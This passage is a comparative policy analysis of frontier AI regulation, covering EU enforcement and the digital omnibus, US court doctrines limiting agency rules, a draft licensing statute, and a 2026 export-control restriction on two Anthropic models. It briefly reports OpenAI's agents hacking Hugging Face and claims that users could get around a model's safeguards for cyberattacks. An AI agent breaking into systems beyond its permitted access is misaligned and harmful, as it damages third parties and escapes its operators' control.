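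The Commission would have more trouble designating a model that is dangerous in only one narrow area. To be designated, a model must have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a company could argue that one dangerous skill does not meet that standard. A specialised biology model might not count as general-purpose, and these procedures would then not apply to it.

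Korea would need a much lower threshold to cover the same model, and Japan could only ask the company to cooperate, at least until its draft bill becomes law. The EU therefore has the best legal tools for this case. But except for the company's duty to notify, every step leading to designation depends on someone choosing to use a power. This is also the main weakness of framework statutes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

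The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, and that fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, about 15,000 times Korea's maximum.

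These powers began on schedule without a decree or another vote, because lawmakers had written the start date into the act in 2024. The Montreal Protocol's scheduled cuts worked similarly.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This first step was modest but quick. By comparison, Korea's safety notice was still a draft that month.

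The AI Office may be too small to use its powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. That could be enough to study a few models closely, but probably not to check every developer's claims while also looking for dangerous models below the threshold. According to Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The incident happened before those powers took effect, so it is better evidence of how little officials could see than of how well they enforce the law.

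### The digital omnibus

The largest change to the act so far came through new legislation. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a law that amends several others at once. The Commission described the proposal in its explanatory memorandum as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens.

The omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk AI. Companies selling stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers argued, correctly, that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. But the delay will be permanent for some products, because systems that go on sale before the new date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have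 a separate 2030 deadline.

The Commission had wanted more discretion over the timing. Under its proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead, which gave companies certainty but prevented the Commission from starting the duties sooner if the standards were ready early.

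Some parts of the omnibus made the law stricter. It banned, from 2 December 2026, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties. It left Article 51 and the main duties for frontier models unchanged.

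The omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, which is fast for a law that needs agreement between Parliament and 27 governments. The negotiators wanted to finish before the high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. If they had missed that date, companies would have faced those duties without the standards they needed. As with the American ban on burying hazardous waste, firms had good reason to want a quick decision. A proposal to lower the compute threshold might take much longer, because it would have no similar deadline and large developers would prefer delay.

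### Tighter or looser than in 2024

The EU's rules for frontier models are tighter than when the act began, because the duties and enforcement powers took effect on the dates set in 2024. The rules for high-risk uses are looser for now because the omnibus postponed the duties. New legislation made the main changes in both directions. By late July, the Commission had not used its delegated power to change the compute threshold.

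| | EU | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in statute | Frontier duties, starting threshold, start dates | Frontier duties, training computation as the measure | General duty to cooperate; no frontier duties |
| Delegated | Threshold, benchmarks, designation criteria | Threshold; details of how companies comply | Plans and guidelines, which are not binding |
| Who can block a change | Parliament or Council, for delegated acts | Nobody outside the government, unless the Assembly passes a law | Nobody outside the government for guidelines; the Diet must pass binding duties |
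| Duty to review | Yearly for bans and high-risk uses; threshold "when necessary" | None for the threshold | Yes, but with no date |

Neither the EU nor Korea has changed its threshold, although only the EU has a duty to update. So far, the EU's advantage comes mostly from the rules lawmakers set at the start. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold and below Korea's, and the EU's fines are large enough to matter to the model's developer.

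The omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt, by 2 August 2027, delegated acts that limit duties for AI in products where other safety laws give equivalent protection, but the Commission has no deadline for reviewing the frontier threshold. This difference provides a useful test of whether deadlines make the Commission act. If it adopts the delegated acts on time and has still not reviewed the threshold, lawmakers could add the threshold to the yearly review in Article 112 and require the Commission to publish a figure each time.

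## How US courts limit delegated AI rules

A framework statute would probably be harder to defend in court in the United States than in Korea or Japan. American judges can strike down a rule if Congress did not clearly give the agency the power to make it, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has made challenges on this ground easier to win. Congress has not passed a framework statute on frontier AI, so no court has ruled on one. The leading cases concern power stations, fishing boats, debit cards and phone subsidies, but their reasoning would also apply to AI.

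### Clear permission for major decisions

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against a plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations. The Clean Air Act let EPA set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA had chosen limits that would push electricity companies to switch from coal to cleaner sources. The Court held that EPA needed clear permission from Congress for a decision of that size, and that this phrase did not provide it.

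Judges apply this rule, called the major questions doctrine, when an agency relies on vague words to claim a power of great economic and political importance, especially one it has not used before. An AI agency could probably still use a general safety power to ask developers for test results, but it would struggle to use the same power to decide which models they may sell.

The Court returned to the doctrine in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most countries under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. Within about a week, he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%. The Court ruled six to three that the law gave the president no power to impose tariffs.

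Only three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. But all three dissenters had joined the majority in *West Virginia*, so the doctrine probably still has six votes in a purely domestic case. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the three who relied on the doctrine, also rejected an exception for emergencies. If a majority adopts that view, an AI agency facing a sudden danger could not expect judges to read its powers more broadly.

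### Judges' own reading of the law

From 1984 until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can consider the agency's view.

At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as an example. She doubted that Congress could see even a week ahead in AI, and thought it would want experts rather than judges to fill gaps in the law. She was in the minority, and if a law applied to "advanced AI" without defining it, a judge would now have the final word on which models it covered.

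Congress can avoid much of this problem by delegating explicitly. Under *Loper Bright*, a law can let an agency define a term, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Judges also still tend to defer to agencies on technical facts, such as whether a model can help someone break into a power grid.

Under *Loper Bright*, courts also owe no deference to an agency that reads a law too leniently. If a US statute mentioned only computation, a court might reject extra conditions like the two in Korea's decree. But someone would have to sue, and a developer can show an injury from a strict rule much more easily than a member of the public can from a lax one.

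*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) gives companies more time to challenge federal rules. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Companies normally have six years to sue, and the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule first harms the company, not when the agency issues it. A company founded in 2040 could therefore challenge an AI rule from 2028. The decision matters more for duties that stay the same, such as incident reporting, than for a compute threshold that officials revise every year, since each revision is a new decision that companies can challenge anyway.

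### How much Congress can hand over

Even a clear delegation can be unconstitutional if Congress gives away its power to make law. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court last struck down laws under this doctrine in 1935.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers asked the Court to apply the rule more strictly. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidise service for groups such as rural and poor customers, without capping the amount. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum because the FCC could not collect more than the subsidies required.

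The FCC also used a private company to run the fund and estimate its costs. The Court accepted this because the FCC kept the final decision. Congress could probably use private auditors for AI on the same terms, but a law that gave an auditor the final decision about a developer would be riskier.

After *Consumers' Research*, US courts would probably uphold a law like Korea's Article 32, because parliament itself chose the duties and the metric and explicitly left the threshold to the government. An American lawyer would still advise adding a sentence stating the threshold's purpose, such as covering models that could cause mass casualties.

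### Dismissing the regulator

The courts have done more damage to the idea of an independent federal AI regulator. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

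On the same day, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case when it dismissed her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). An AI regulator that writes rules and takes companies to court would resemble the Federal Trade Commission much more than a central bank.

A board with staggered terms would therefore give much less protection than it appears to. In the earlier illustration, a balanced board cut parliament's loss from 5 to 1. A president who can dismiss the other party's appointees can destroy that balance, which could raise the loss back to 5. Congress can still set limits in the statute, which a new agency head cannot change. States can also protect their own regulators, since *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers.

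### A licence before release

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency and tells it to "ensure the safety of advanced AI". After publishing a draft and taking comments, the agency issues a final rule requiring a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer with a finished model then sues in a federal district court.

The developer first asks the judge to suspend the rule until the case is over. The judge considers how likely the developer is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. This stage can move fast. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a vaccination rule covering 84 million people about ten weeks after the government issued it.

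The agency has a sensible argument for licensing, because checks after release come too late once a developer has published a model's weights. Before 2024, a court might have accepted licensing as a reasonable reading of "ensure the safety". Now the judge has to decide whether Congress gave the agency the power to license.

The developer would argue that officials in the vaccination case relied on a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", which is about as broad as the AI clause. It would add that the licences affect a huge industry and that no agency has licensed general-purpose software before. The agency could reply that Congress created it to deal with AI, whereas in the vaccination case officials stretched a workplace law to cover a public health problem. That difference is real, but the developer would probably still win because Congress did not mention licences or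 any power to block a release.

If the judge sided with the agency on this point, the developer could argue that Congress had delegated too much power, but it would probably lose that argument after *Consumers' Research*. It could also argue that the agency had ignored important evidence. The success of that argument would depend on how carefully the agency had explained its rule.

The losing side would then appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court. The tariff case ended about a year after the first tariffs. The power station case took nearly seven years from EPA's plan to the final ruling, and the plan never took effect because the Court had suspended it. If judges suspended the licensing rule too, developers could release models without a licence until the case ended.

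The vague clause could delay licences, even though Congress might prefer it because it would be easier to pass. In an invented example, the vague law passes in one year, the agency takes another year to write the rule, and courts suspend the rule for two years before deciding the case. The rule has a 25% chance of surviving, in which case licences begin in year four. If it falls, Congress needs three more years to pass a clear law and the agency needs another to implement it, so licences begin in year eight. The average wait is seven years. If Congress had instead started with a clear law that took three years to pass and one to implement, licences would begin in year four, provided judges left the law in force.

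### Redrafting the power

Congress's tariff laws are a good guide to what judges accept. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts listed several that explicitly delegate the power to impose tariffs and limit its use. One caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days, and others require an investigation and public hearings first. A licensing power written the same way might read as follows.

1. Nobody may release a covered model in the United States without a licence from the agency.
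2. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The agency may lower this figure by rule, but not below 10^24. It may also add models that show a dangerous capability listed in this act in a published test.
3. The agency must decide on an application within 60 days. It must grant the licence unless it finds, in writing and on the basis of tests, that release would create a substantial risk of mass casualties or serious damage to critical infrastructure.
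4. In an emergency, the agency may suspend access to a model immediately for up to 30 days. It must publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and needs a court's approval to extend the suspension.
5. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its publication, and cannot raise the same objection later in an enforcement case.

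| Developer's argument | Under "ensure the safety of advanced AI" | Under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Congress did not clearly authorise licences | Probably succeeds | Fails, because the law itself requires them |
| The agency misread which models the law covers | The judge decides what "advanced AI" means | Weak if the agency stays within the stated range |
| Congress delegated too much | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |
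| An old rule harms a new company | The company may be able to sue years later | Barred after 60 days |
| A licence restricts free speech | Unsettled | Unsettled, though deadlines and court review help |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix by drafting the statute differently. Courts are very suspicious of laws that require people to get official permission before they speak, and nobody knows whether courts would treat model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

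The redraft still gives officials wide discretion. They could lower the threshold by a factor of 100 without a vote in Congress, or cover a dangerous model that needed little computation to train. Korea's government has the first power but not the second. Under the redraft, developers also would not get a licence automatically if the agency missed its 60-day deadline, so they would have a reason to lobby for more examiners.

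### The letter of 12 June

The executive branch can also restrict AI models under older laws that courts scrutinise much less. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

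Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Officials had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Applying one to every foreign user of a product was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

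The government thought that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein reports that former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had demonstrated this. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right because no assessment had been published.

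The legal basis was also doubtful. Someone who queries a model receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as releasing the technology, partly because Commerce had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although its letter covered nearly all foreigners.

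Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would normally settle such a question without deferring to Commerce. But the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual route to court. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their authority under the statute, but those cases are harder to win. The letter also received little checking inside the government. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that it did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

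Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used the models, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce restored access about a week later, which probably left the judge with much less to decide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable's return to 30 June, after 18 days, while other accounts give 1 July. Commerce had also eased the restriction on Mythos by allowing a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use it (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

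Courts review some national security powers. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about how the military could use its models. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But in a parallel case, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Court review makes officials defend their reasons in public, though it does not guarantee a clear or quick answer.

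### Voluntary testing under pressure

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the President could not have imposed one without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

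After 12 June, developers had good reason to cooperate anyway. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a general release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that if they did not follow the order's procedure, his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. This seems right about the largest developers. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release will treat a request much like an order, and it has little to challenge in court because it formally agreed.

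The system is much harder to examine than an ordinary licence. The order lets officials classify the tests that determine which models it covers, and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House finished the framework in early August but decided not to publish it, so companies outside its meetings had to guess what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes leaked terms that would require developers, during the review, to limit their own employees' access to a model, store it securely and log who used it.

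By October the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raises all three issues in *The Many Open Questions*. The secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. In the August article, Conner imagines an administration giving only one political party early access before an election.

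In the 2026 episode, an administration that had promised to deregulate AI tightened control in one evening, using a law that does not mention AI models, and dropped the restriction less than three weeks later. This is some evidence against the usual complaint that delegation leads to weak rules. The administration acted quickly, but developers learned little about what would make a model safe enough to release.

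### What California lets officials change

California has taken almost the opposite approach. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, sets two thresholds that officials cannot change. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Possible change | What officials can do |
|---|---|
| New compute or revenue threshold | The Department of Technology can only recommend it to the legislature |
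| Accept federal incident reports in place of California's | The Office of Emergency Services can do this by regulation |
| How developers submit incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services sets up the system |
| New safety duties | Only the legislature can add them |

The Department of Technology must make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider federal and international thresholds, and whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them. This duty to review is stronger than Korea's. A published recommendation would make it awkward for legislators to do nothing, but they could still leave the threshold at 10^26.

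California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule only if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. If the federal government later weakens the rule, the office must withdraw its approval.

Federal court doctrines did not require California to be this cautious, because they concern federal agencies and statutes. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let state officials update the definition of a covered model by regulation, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act also keeps its threshold in the statute, though it gives officials more power to write rules.

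### Protection from officials or an obstacle to safety

Supporters of the courts' limits can cite June 2026 as their main example of how an official with broad power can shut down one company's product while leaving similar ones on sale, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. The limits also protect developers from a president who changes a rule every few days, as happened with tariffs. Legislators can still create a licensing system by voting for one.

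People who want faster safety rules reply that Congress rarely passes major technology laws, and that the courts have made its task harder. Callander and Krehbiel's work on legislative gridlock helps explain why. Legislators who could not agree on licences might once have passed a vague safety clause and let an agency decide. That compromise achieves much less if judges will not let the agency use the clause for anything important. Legislators must then settle the hardest issue before they can pass a law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate.

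This second argument is more convincing about Congress than about the courts. Judges have not stopped Congress from letting an agency set a threshold, list dangerous capabilities or use an emergency power, provided Congress does so explicitly. They have mainly stopped agencies from claiming large new powers under old laws. This limit will cause harm if a serious danger appears before Congress has passed anything, and agencies cannot prevent that harm by drafting carefully.

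The larger problem is that the limits apply unevenly. An agency that publishes a draft licensing rule, answers comments and explains its evidence gives a developer many grounds for a court challenge. An official who sends a private letter under export law avoids most of those challenges. The current system therefore discourages rules that outsiders can check, while still letting officials impose rules privately.

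Critics and developers agree on much of the remedy. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them. Rozenshtein wants a legal framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. Under the emergency clause in the redraft above, the government could have suspended Fable 5 just as quickly and for the same 18 days, but it would have had to publish its reasons.
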